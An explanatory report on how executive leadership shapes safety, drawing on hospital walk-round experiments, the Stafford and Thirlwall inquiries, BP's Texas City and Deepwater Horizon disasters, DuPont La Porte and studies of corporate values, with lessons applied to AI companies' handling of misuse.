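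Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that safety and quality were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas that managers visited and stayed at 3.8 in comparable areas elsewhere. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered the score by 0.17 points, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes across visited areas. The margin of error allows for a drop of anywhere from almost nothing to about a third of a point. So the harm was small, possibly close to zero, but a worthwhile average benefit looks unlikely.

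The average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11 of them. Tucker and Singer suspect the visits raised expectations that the hospitals then failed to meet. In one emergency department, they watched a manager spend a whole meeting collecting views on which problems mattered most, leaving no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of its problems, and its score fell by 31%. At another hospital, the safety officer said that asking about problems made staff more aware of them, and that staff then resented the lack of solutions.

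One of the most improved areas was a ward whose medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. Senior managers saw the difficulty for themselves and agreed with staff to move the room. The chief operating officer called it a little thing, but said it looked different once you had watched people struggle with it.

Two statistical results support the researchers' explanation. Nurses' ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy. They also improved more where senior managers took personal responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Solving more of the most serious problems made no detectable difference to the ratings.

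The effect of personal responsibility is smaller than the paper's text implies. Tucker and Singer write that a one-standard-deviation rise (23 percentage points) in the share of problems assigned to senior managers went with a gain of 0.79 points. Their table fits a different reading, in which 0.79 is the gain from assigning every problem to a senior manager instead of none. A rise of 23 percentage points would then go with a gain of about 0.18, roughly enough to cancel the programme's average harm.

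A third result fits the explanation less well. The share of problems that an area acted on had no clear relation to the change in its score. If disappointment over unsolved problems fully explained the scores, areas that solved more of them should have done better. Perhaps nurses care less about how many problems are solved than about whether someone senior visibly takes charge. But hospitals chose which problems to solve and whom to assign to them, so the random assignment supports the finding that visits alone did not help, but not the explanation for it. The analysis of easy and serious problems also covers only 24 areas in eight hospitals.

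The hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents, so this experiment also measured opinion. Tucker and Singer checked publicly available figures, such as deaths and readmissions, but found no relation to the programme.

Later work has looked at whether staff hear what came of their suggestions. *Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds* (Sexton, Adair and colleagues, 2018) surveyed staff at 31 hospitals in Michigan. Where more of the staff had received feedback after a walk-round, they rated the safety culture more highly and reported less burnout. The survey was taken at one point in time, and well-run wards are probably better at giving feedback and at much else, so it can't show that the feedback caused these results. Its findings do agree with the experiment's. Singer told Relias Media, in *Popularity of safety walks surges*, that hospitals unwilling to commit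 to the practice should do something else, because leaders who ask about problems and then do nothing create a "negative spiral".

An executive who asks about problems but does not act on them shows a gap between words and deeds, which researchers have studied in nursing teams under the term "behavioural integrity". Harvard School of Public Health advises acting on known problems before generating more reports, based on the experiment in *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm*.

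### Leadership and learning after an incident

Walk-rounds are meant to prevent harm, whereas Ginsburg and colleagues (2010) studied what hospitals do after something has gone wrong, which is closer to incident response at an AI company. They surveyed 54 patient safety officers and 282 patient care managers at 49 acute care hospitals in Canada. The managers rated their hospital's formal leadership for safety, which comes from people in senior posts, and its informal leadership. The study examined how these ratings related to how much the hospital learned from events of different severity.

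*Importance of Leadership Style towards Quality of Care Measures in Healthcare Settings*, a systematic review, reports that stronger formal leadership was associated with more learning from major near misses, with a coefficient of 0.467. Leadership was also related to whether hospitals spread the lessons of major events, and this relation was stronger in smaller hospitals. One reason may be that chief executives in small hospitals work closer to the staff who need to make changes.

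On average, hospitals scored 3.63 for analysing major events, but 2.86 for telling others what they had learned and 2.53 for learning from minor events. An organisation can investigate a mistake thoroughly and still fail to warn other wards, which may then repeat it. The equivalent at an AI company would be to write a careful report on how users got round the image filter but never share it with the team building the video tool.

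The study's main weakness is that it relies on self-reports collected at one time from people in the hospitals. It did not follow hospitals to see whether those that learned more had fewer incidents. Managers may also think better of their leaders because their hospital handles incidents well. Evidence on this question remains limited. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, set out to gather studies of how leaders' responses relate to later reporting, speaking up and repeated harm, and its subtitle refers to "evidence gaps in safety behaviors".

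### What boards pay attention to

Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 US hospitals for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*. Fewer than half said that quality of care was one of the board's top two priorities. Boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to give quality that priority and to review figures on it regularly. At hospitals with poor results, no chair who answered thought the hospital was worse than typical, and more than half thought it was better. Singer, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern among senior managers, but the board chairs were further from the wards and even less aware of a problem.

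Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) tried to trace how hospital boards affect patient care, using surveys of hospitals in the United States and England. Hospitals with better management practices delivered better care, and hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely. Chief executives are linked to workplace injuries in the same way, through several layers of staff.

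Both studies compare hospitals at a single point in time, so neither can show what would happen if a board changed its habits. A well-run hospital may attract capable directors and also give them good figures to discuss. Still, the findings suggest that outsiders assessing an AI company could check whether its board regularly sees figures on abuse and knows how they compare with other companies'.

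### How targets reached the wards

A board's priorities can also harm patients. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in England were badly neglected, and some were left without help to eat, drink or reach a toilet. Robert Francis, a barrister, led a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, the public body that ran the hospital. In his 2013 report, he concluded that the trust's board had put national waiting-time targets, balanced finances and its bid for foundation trust status, which brought more independence, ahead of acceptable care.

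One of the targets was a maximum wait of four hours for emergency patients. It was meant to help patients, and no executive had to order anyone to harm them. The trust was short of nurses, partly because it had cut staff to save money, so the emergency department often could not meet the target honestly. A nurse there testified that staff feared the consequences of missing the target and regularly falsified waiting times. The figures that reached the board therefore made care look better than it was.

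Suppose 100 patients arrive at a hospital department in a day. The target is to treat 98 of them within four hours, but the department can treat only 80. If staff alter 18 records to meet the target, the department reports success and loses its best argument for more nurses, because accurate records would have shown managers that it needs them. The same could happen at an AI company with a target for answering abuse reports within 24 hours, if an automatic reply or a closed ticket counted as an answer.

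According to written evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a more recent public inquiry into deaths at another English hospital, this pressure passes from national bodies through regional offices and regulators to local executives, who find it hard to object and come to see bad news from clinicians as unwelcome. The evidence adds that some of the key targets are meant to improve safety and quality, and that clinicians sometimes resist useful changes. Another submission quotes Francis on trusts that tend towards "a culture of self-promotion rather than critical analysis and openness".

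Hospital executives both created pressure and passed it on from above, so it is hard to separate their own contribution from the effect of national policy. A different chief executive at Stafford would have faced the same national targets. But many other hospitals faced those targets too, and few failed their patients so badly, so local leadership probably mattered as well.

### Warnings at the Countess of Chester

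The Thirlwall Inquiry shows how executives can respond to a warning that reaches them. It examined the Countess of Chester Hospital, where Lucy Letby was a nurse on the neonatal unit. Courts have convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. She maintains her innocence, and the inquiry did not review the convictions, according to ABC News' *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026).

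Lady Justice Thirlwall, who led the inquiry, published her findings on 15 September 2026. She found a gulf between the hospital's leaders and its clinicians, and a complete failure to protect babies despite repeated concerns from doctors, as Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*. Nobody seemed to have understood that staff who suspect a colleague of deliberate harm must act to protect patients, even if they are not sure the colleague is guilty.

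Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, writes that the inquiry criticised the hospital's chief executive, medical director and nursing director for obstructing a police investigation. The inquiry found that they were unwilling to take the consultant paediatricians' concerns seriously and acted to protect the hospital's reputation. These findings came from an inquiry rather than a court, and in September 2026 police were still investigating whether three former senior managers had committed gross negligence manslaughter.

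Thirlwall said that nurses, doctors and managers had all made errors, and that people at every level, not only executives, had failed to start the procedures for protecting children. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, she also noted that the hospital's annual reports put a strong emphasis on finance, though this is weak evidence of why anyone ignored a warning.

Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, thinks the inquiry was too lenient with the board. Directors discussed the deaths several times. At an extraordinary meeting in July 2016, they accepted what the executives had done or proposed, although the cause of the deaths was uncertain and consultants had raised concerns about Letby. One non-executive director, a part-time board member from outside the management, challenged this and raised it with the nursing director. Others sided with the chair, and the board changed its mind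 about involving the police only in May 2017.

Ham points out that non-executive directors typically work three or four days a month, often lack clinical expertise and depend on the executives for information. Such a board has the authority to overrule its executives but will rarely know when it should. The director who did object had once run a local authority, so perhaps executive experience made the reassurances easier to question.

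The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends limiting executives' discretion with a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a member of staff may have deliberately harmed a patient. Under the protocol, managers must act at once on any concern raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They may drop a concern only if it is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgement. The inquiry also recommends that hospital boards monitor all deaths of babies and children, and that every trust have a fixed route for bringing worrying patterns to senior managers.

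A rule like this harms some innocent people, because some suspicions are wrong. Suppose doctors raise 50 such concerns across the country and five are correct. Acting on all 50 protects patients in five hospitals but removes 45 innocent people from their wards while someone investigates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long investigations take and how much harm a guilty person would do in the meantime. Public inquiries don't examine mistaken suspicions that managers sensibly dismissed, so they are likely to make the case for acting look simpler than it was. Still, an executive who worries about the hospital's reputation is poorly suited to make that judgement alone.

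Acting on a mistaken suspicion does less harm at an AI company than at a hospital, where it can interrupt a nurse's career. If a reviewer suspects that users are making sexual images of children with a new editing feature, the company can switch off the feature for a day while it checks. A false alarm costs some revenue and annoys customers.

### What carries over to an AI company

The advice to ask frontline staff also applies to AI companies. A chief executive's belief that the company takes misuse seriously is poor evidence that it does. The people who read abuse reports, test filters and answer victims' emails are more likely to know. Their answers may be obscured if a survey averages them with everyone else's.

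The walk-round experiments also suggest how to judge a chief executive who makes a show of visiting the safety team. The useful facts are which problems the team raised, which executive became responsible for each, and what had changed three months later. A company could publish these facts without revealing how to get round its filters.

Tucker and Singer's finding about easy problems applies less well to model misuse. In a hospital, each repair removes some danger regardless of the others. If ten faulty beds each injure one patient a year, repairing five prevents five injuries a year. But people who misuse a model look for whatever still works. If ten wordings get past an image filter and the company blocks five, users who share tips online can switch to the other five, and the number of abusive images may hardly fall. Easy repairs may improve morale and build skill, but a company cannot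 count them as progress until someone retests the filter.

The greatest difference between hospitals and AI companies is that hospital errors harm the hospital's own patients, while misuse mostly harms people outside the company. Nurses see the patient who fell, and the patient's family knows where it happened. An engineer who works on an image model will probably never meet a person whose face a stranger put on a naked body. The victim may live in another country and not know which company's tool made the picture.

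In Texas, the executives asked nurses whether they had harmed any patients recently. If a chief executive asked the engineers behind an image tool whether they had harmed anyone, the engineers could truthfully say they knew of nobody. Walk-rounds bring out what staff already know, so an AI company would also have to gather reports from victims, support organisations and researchers who search for abusive images. Executives decide whether the company pays for that work and whether anyone senior reads the results.

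Distance may also weaken the pressure staff put on their leaders. The paediatricians in Chester had professional standing and a duty to the babies in their care, yet they struggled to get three executives to act even after raising concerns repeatedly. Employees at an AI company usually have neither, so a leader who does not want to hear about misuse may meet less resistance than those executives did.

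## What do chemical and oil disasters show about signals from the top?

A refinery can run for years without an explosion, so its managers need some other way to tell whether it is safe. Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, relied on the injury rate, and in July 2004 the site reported its lowest rate ever. Eight months later, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and other personal accidents. Engineers use the term process safety for preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. A site can do well on one and badly on the other, because measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, don't keep a corroded pipe from leaking.

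Two investigations examined the role of BP's leaders in the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). On the board's advice, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel reviewed safety at all five of BP's US refineries.

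### How the tower overflowed

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. When the liquid was 158 feet deep, a faulty gauge showed it at about eight feet and falling. A separate alarm failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to see through.

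The liquid spilled over the top, forced open three relief valves and filled a drum with a tall stack open to the air. It then shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He made mistakes, but they were common ones. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and nobody had reported it.

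### From London to the control room

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with the American oil company Amoco. In 1999 BP's chief executive, John Browne, set a target for business units to cut cash costs by at least 25% by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told refinery leaders to treat the figure as a directive. Texas City cut its fixed costs by about 23% within a year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the effects of this cut and later spending pressure to the unit that exploded.

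| Pressure from above | What the refinery did | State of the unit on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Cut fixed costs by 25% (1999) | Merged two control-board jobs into one, then added a third unit to the job | One operator ran three units while also restarting the tower |
| The same target, and tight budgets afterwards | Cut training staff and replaced classroom teaching with computer lessons | Operators had no simulator and no training in the danger of overfilling a tower |
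| Limit capital spending (2002) | Left the unit out of a new flare system, which allowed a smaller pipe and saved $150,000 | The drum released vapour into the air instead of sending it to a flare to burn |
| Keep to budgets and schedules | Restarted the unit before repairing instruments that managers knew were faulty | The gauge misled the operator |

The link from costs to staffing is the best documented. When the refinery merged the two jobs in 1999, its own safety review recommended a second operator for start-ups. Another review repeated the advice in 2001, and an experienced supervisor raised it again by email in November 2004. BP had calculated that running the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions.

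Between 1998 and 2004, the training department that served Texas City and BP's neighbouring plants also lost half its budget and shrank from 28 staff to eight. Its head later told colleagues that the money the explosion would cost could have bought several simulators for every unit at the refinery.

The open stack is harder to blame on BP alone. In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project that would have replaced all such stacks at the refinery. The refinery's fixed costs also fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, much of it before the merger. BP's executives took over a weakened plant and then asked for more savings.

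BP rejected the investigators' account of the role of budget decisions. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesman said the company's own inquiry had not identified them as root causes. The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety, but it concluded the company had not always provided enough. Total maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase was spent on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

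The target could do damage without any executive intending harm. But it did not fully determine what each refinery did, because the leader of another BP refinery considered the 25% cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full.

### What executives knew

The warnings came early enough for someone to act. In 2002 a new site director at BP's Texas City refinery found its equipment "in complete decline" and commissioned a study. Executives in London saw the study, which reported more than 80 leaks of flammable or toxic hydrocarbons in two years and serious concern about a major accident. That October, BP's vice president for refining told the refineries that their finances were in "crisis mode", and Texas City cut costs again. Later that month, a follow-up study linked the refinery's condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending.

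Three major accidents killed three workers at a BP refinery in 2004. That autumn, BP's refining leadership asked for a 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

He also commissioned a survey of 1,080 employees, which found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". According to the survey, workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Refinery managers presented the main findings to two vice presidents in February 2005. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

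Browne himself may have known much less. Each refinery reported to its division, which merged the reports before sending them up. The division's 2004 report to the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety performance and left out the three major accidents. Browne's cost target reached the refinery unchanged, but news of its effects did not reach him in full.

Improving injury rates reassured the executives who did hear the warnings. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that senior leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City, but held back because injury rates had improved. When they acted in 2004, they approved a campaign to make workers follow safety rules, which did little to fix old pipes and broken gauges.

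### What the bonuses counted

The bonus plan at BP's Texas City refinery gave cost measures a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, a standard US statistic that excludes deaths, so the deaths of three workers in 2004 did not lower anyone's bonus under that measure. After that year, BP's vice president for refining raised the site's bonus scores, and the site leader thanked supervisors for the safety efforts behind the increase.

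The refinery completed 95% of its process safety repairs and other corrective actions on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager pointed out that the fall had followed the removal of on-time completion from the bonus formula in 2003. One comparison at one site cannot prove that the change in the formula caused the fall, especially since money was short at the time. Over the same two years, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year.

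An injury rate can fall while a site becomes more dangerous. Suppose a refinery has 40 injuries a year and a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Its managers halve the injuries but put off repairs, which raises the chance of an explosion to 1 in 20. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 to 0.75 a year. But in 19 years out of 20 there is no explosion, and the site reports half as many injuries as before.

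A manager who runs this refinery for two years has about a 90% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's review. The consultants who surveyed the staff noted that managers found it easier to put off maintenance because they might be gone before the consequences came.

### One chief executive, five refineries

The Baker Panel criticised Browne by name. He was famous for his speeches on climate change, but the panel found only a few statements by him on process safety. It concluded that the US refineries would probably have performed better if he had shown comparable leadership on process safety. The panel said this was a judgement in hindsight. It could not test that judgement, and it had not set out to find the root causes of the explosion.

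All five refineries in its staff survey had the same chief executive, so the results give some idea of how much a chief executive's tone can explain. Among operators, 12% at Cherry Point in Washington State disagreed that refinery managers put a high priority on process safety through actions and not just slogans, compared with 29% at Texas City and 54% at Toledo, Ohio. The results would have been more alike if Browne's tone alone had determined them.

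The panel carried out its review in 2006, so the explosion probably lowered the scores at Texas City. But the explosion cannot easily explain why Toledo's scores were even worse, and neither can the mergers, because Toledo was the only one of the five refineries that BP had owned before them. Local managers evidently mattered a great deal. However, the panel also found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, including Cherry Point, and a shared weakness is more likely to come from headquarters.

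### New leadership and Deepwater Horizon

CBS News reported that BP promised to carry out the panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor who would report to the board for five years. Browne left in May 2007 over an untrue statement to a court about his private life. BP had already named his successor, Tony Hayward, when MarketWatch (2007) covered the panel's report. Hayward said he would focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations.

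In October 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, proposed fining BP a record $87 million over Texas City. It cited BP for failing to correct 270 hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion, and for 439 new wilful violations. BP contested the findings, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards.

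By then BP had suffered a worse disaster. On 20 April 2010, gas burst out of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Earlier on the day of the explosion, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure readings indicated it wasn't, but the crew explained them away and carried on.

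Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has examined a visit that senior managers from BP and Transocean made to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The managers reached the drillers' cabin while the crew was puzzling over the test, but did not question the crew closely about it. Like the hospital executives on their walk-rounds, they had gone to the right place, but they were looking for hazards that could hurt one person at a time.

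Three years of new leadership and firm statements did not prevent the Macondo blowout, though the case is an imperfect test of whether such signals work. BP had concentrated its safety reforms on refining, where the previous explosion had happened. The Baker Panel's remit and the monitor it recommended covered refineries, but Macondo belonged to the exploration business. Hayward was also less of a change than he seemed, because he had run the exploration business from 2003 until he became chief executive.

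### Hopkins's argument about structure

In his book *Organising for Safety*, which Process Safety Training summarises under the same title, Hopkins argues that an organisation's structure creates its culture. Decentralised companies let production and profit come before safety, while central control of risk encourages careful operation. He thinks companies misunderstand where culture comes from when they use posters and workshops to change what workers believe and expect safer behaviour to follow.

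His argument is about who can overrule whom. Suppose an engineer at a refinery wants to shut a unit for a week to replace a pipe. If she reports to the refinery manager, whose bonus depends on output, he can refuse, and he also controls her pay and promotion. Nobody above him has to hear about the disagreement. If she reports instead to a chief engineer at headquarters, who reports to the chief executive, the manager has to take his case to someone above him. He may still win, but someone senior has to make the decision knowing the risk.

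The process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery had helped write an article about accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, warning that counts of lost working days are a poor measure of process safety. But according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, he had no direct line to the site's leader. He reported to a health and safety manager who knew little about process safety and whose bonus depended on personal injury figures.

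BP's drilling business had the same weakness in 2010. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a summary of Hopkins's work, describes safety experts with very little power and no strong reporting line to the centre. Hopkins told Safety Solutions that he recommends a chief risk officer with real authority who reports to the chief executive. Elon Musk holds nearly the opposite view, that safety needs no separate team.

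Amoco's history only partly supports Hopkins's theory. Before the merger, Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled the group, and process safety then declined, as Hopkins would predict. But the Texas City refinery had the group's support when Amoco refused to pay for replacing the open stacks. The refinery also did not follow Amoco's written standard, which required refineries to phase out such stacks. Safety specialists may change little if they can write rules but cannot enforce or fund them.

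A reporting line also helps only if the person at the top wants to know about problems. Several of the Texas City warnings reached senior executives, who had set the cost targets. Hopkins's structure would have made the warnings harder to ignore, but it could not have forced anyone to act on them.

### What BP changed after 2010

Hayward's successor, Bob Dudley, adopted something close to Hopkins's design in autumn 2010. He created a Safety and Operational Risk division whose head reported to him. The division placed its own specialists inside refineries and drilling projects, with authority to intervene in technical decisions. Dudley also broke up the exploration business so that its parts reported to him separately, and he based bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety alone.

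BP reported in its annual reports that its most serious leaks and other process safety events then fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. This was a large fall in the right kind of measure. But BP counted the events itself, and it was selling assets to pay for the oil spill. It sold the Texas City and Carson refineries in 2013, so other companies then reported some of the leaks. Dudley changed the structure, the bonuses and the leadership at nearly the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the structure contributed.

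The improvement did not protect every site. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, which BP operated and co-owned. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) linked that fire to Texas City as a case in which lessons from earlier accidents were already public. Operators at Toledo had also given the bleakest answers in the 2006 survey. The survey came sixteen years before the fire, too early to count as a forecast, but together they suggest that a reorganisation at headquarters can take a long time to affect work in a control room.

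Most of the evidence for Hopkins's argument comes from disasters, so it may overlook decentralised companies that never had one. His account of how safety specialists lose arguments is persuasive, and the BP documents support it in detail. It remains uncertain how much a better reporting line reduces accidents. Hopkins doubts that companies have learned much. In *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much* (Kerin, 2024), an interview about a British chemical disaster of 1974, he credits lawmakers with far more change than companies.

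### DuPont's good habits

BP's leaders paid too little attention to process safety, but DuPont's leaders clearly did not ignore safety. The company began as a gunpowder maker whose founder lived beside his mills, and it later sold safety training to other companies. One of its retired vice presidents sat on the Baker Panel, whose report noted that many people considered DuPont's safety programme among the best in the industry.

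On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic gas, escaped at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, and killed four workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) traces the deaths to a 2011 project that connected the plant's waste gas pipes to a new incinerator. Liquid kept collecting in the pipes. Instead of correcting the design, DuPont told workers to drain it inside the building every day, without requiring extra breathing protection.

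On the night of the accident, workers had been trying to clear a blocked pipe. They did not realise that they had succeeded and that methyl mercaptan was flowing into the waste gas pipes. When pressure rose there, they assumed it was the usual problem and went to drain the liquid.

Other protections had failed too. DuPont had set the gas alarms to sound only at levels well above what was safe for workers, and the building had no lights or sirens to warn people inside. Staff had grown used to the smell and went to investigate leaks without breathing equipment. Auditors had reported the building's poor ventilation about five years earlier. Neither rooftop fan was working that night, despite an "urgent" repair order almost a month old, but the leak was so large that working fans would probably not have saved anyone.

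The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2015) had already noted the contrast with DuPont's reputation, saying in a public presentation that the company had good personal safety performance but poor process safety performance. La Porte was the third DuPont site where the board had investigated a fatal accident since 2010, and the board had never before investigated deaths at three sites of one company.

DuPont's La Porte plant was once a leader in designing hazards out of its processes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*. It made major changes after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. But Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Report Lists Multiple DuPont Failures Behind LaPorte Deaths* (2019) reports that when the board published its final report on the 2014 release,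 its head said the company had put off improvements that could have prevented it.

DuPont's case is more troubling than BP's for anyone who trusts visible leadership. Its managers' attention to everyday injuries seems to have been sincere, and it probably prevented many. But the investigators faulted how the plant assessed its process safety culture. A staff survey can show a strong safety climate if the questions are mostly about the kind of safety the company is good at.

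### Pledges across the industry

DuPont also belonged to Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the US chemical industry started in 1989 to restore trust after Bhopal. Chief executives pledged that their companies would follow principles on health, safety and the environment. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members kept the pledge, and the industry association did not expel those that broke it.

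King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US plants reported between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than similar companies and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without penalties, because companies with poor records can join to share the group's good name.

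Members might have improved even more slowly without the programme, since the dirtiest plants may be the hardest to clean. Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

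So the same programme may have failed on pollution and succeeded on accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the member's own plant, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may keep a promise more faithfully when breaking it would hurt them too. Misuse of an AI model is more like emissions because it mostly harms people outside the company, so the result on accidents is less encouraging for voluntary AI pledges than it first appears.

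### A reassuring number at an AI company

An AI company can make the same mistake with its filters that BP made with its injury rate. Suppose the company that built the photo editor tests its filter each month with 1,000 plainly worded requests to undress someone. The filter blocks 990, and the chief executive tells the board that it is 99% effective. But users have found a phrase that always gets past the filter and have used it to make 50,000 abusive images. The monthly figure stays at 99% because the phrase isn't in the test.

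The figure is accurate, as BP's injury rate was, but it measures the easier problem. If bonuses depend on it, the team will work on plain requests, which are already nearly solved. Better measures would include how often skilled testers get past the safeguards with new wordings, how many known gaps are still open past their deadline, and how many abusive images appear in a random sample of the tool's output.

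Explosions are rare, so BP's managers could go years without seeing evidence that they were wrong. People may misuse an image tool every day, and a company that samples its output can count the abuse within a week. An AI company therefore has less excuse than BP for relying on a proxy, but it may be able to do so for longer. The Texas City explosion caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion, which forced BP to re-examine its figures, whereas an image tool keeps running when people abuse it, and those people count as active users.

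## Do executives' public words about safety predict what their companies do?

Chemical companies whose chief executives signed Responsible Care pledges did not reliably run cleaner plants. Most large companies now publish similar statements about their values, so researchers can test such statements at more companies. *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared the values companies advertise with employees' opinions of their managers.

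### Values on the website and values at work

For the 2013 working-paper version, Guiso and colleagues read the websites of the large US companies in the S&P 500 and found that 85% had a section on corporate values. About 80% advertised innovation and 70% integrity. But companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the others, had no higher stock market valuation and faced just as many class-action lawsuits. They did have more satisfied customers, perhaps because companies write these pages with customers in mind.

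Guiso and colleagues suspect that many of the statements are "cheap talk". Dishonest companies can claim integrity on a website as easily as honest ones. An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), also found no relation between the values a company advertised and those its employees, or even its managers, held. According to a summary by getAbstract, Donald Sull of MIT and his colleagues likewise found no positive link between the values companies announce and how well employees think the companies practise them.

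Employees' opinions of management were more informative. Guiso and colleagues used surveys of 410,521 full-time employees at 679 companies, which the Great Place to Work Institute had collected for its ranking of employers. Employees rated from 1 to 5 how true it was that "Management's actions match its words" and that management was honest and ethical in business. Among the listed companies, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets) and 0.09 standard deviations in profitability.

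Both relations are modest, but they held after the researchers adjusted for employees' general contentment, using answers to questions that should have little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The researchers don't claim that integrity caused the success, since a profitable company can also afford to keep more of its promises. The study measured financial outcomes, so it gives only indirect evidence about safety.

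Employees of listed companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. Among listed companies, ratings were lower where one shareholder owned at least 5%. This fits poorly with the evidence from coal mines, where attentive large investors seemed to make managers more careful. But a 5% stake is far short of control, and neither study measured how dominant founders behave.

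### When a leader's words and actions differ

Behavioural integrity is how closely a leader's actions match their words, as staff see it. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, examined how it relates to errors in 54 nursing teams. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012), the teams worked in four Belgian hospitals, and each had a head nurse and at least three other nurses. The nurses rated, among other things, whether their head nurse always practised the safety protocols he or she preached. Six months later, the researchers looked at treatment errors.

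Teams whose head nurse matched words with actions gave safety a higher priority, and their members felt safer admitting mistakes. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, presumably because they made fewer, but teams whose members felt safer admitting mistakes reported more, presumably because they hid fewer.

A better leader can therefore make the official figures look worse. Suppose a hospital team makes 20 errors a year and reports 10. Under a head nurse whose word the team trusts, it makes 15 errors and reports 12. Recorded errors rise by a fifth, although patients are safer. An AI company may likewise be improving when its staff start to report more gaps in an image filter.

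Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013), in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, measured injuries separately from injury reporting. They surveyed 658 nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart. The nurses listed their own injuries, such as needle pricks, and said which ones they had reported to the hospital. On average, nurses said they had reported between 60% and 71% of their injuries.

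Nurses who saw a close match between their head nurse's words and actions had fewer injuries a year later (r = −0.19, or about 4% of the variation in injuries). They also reported a slightly larger share of their injuries (r = 0.09). Halbesleben and colleagues found that a model in which perceived integrity influences injuries fitted the data better than the reverse. But injuries in the first survey also correlated with perceived integrity a year later (r = −0.21), so the influence may run both ways, as it seems to with safety climate.

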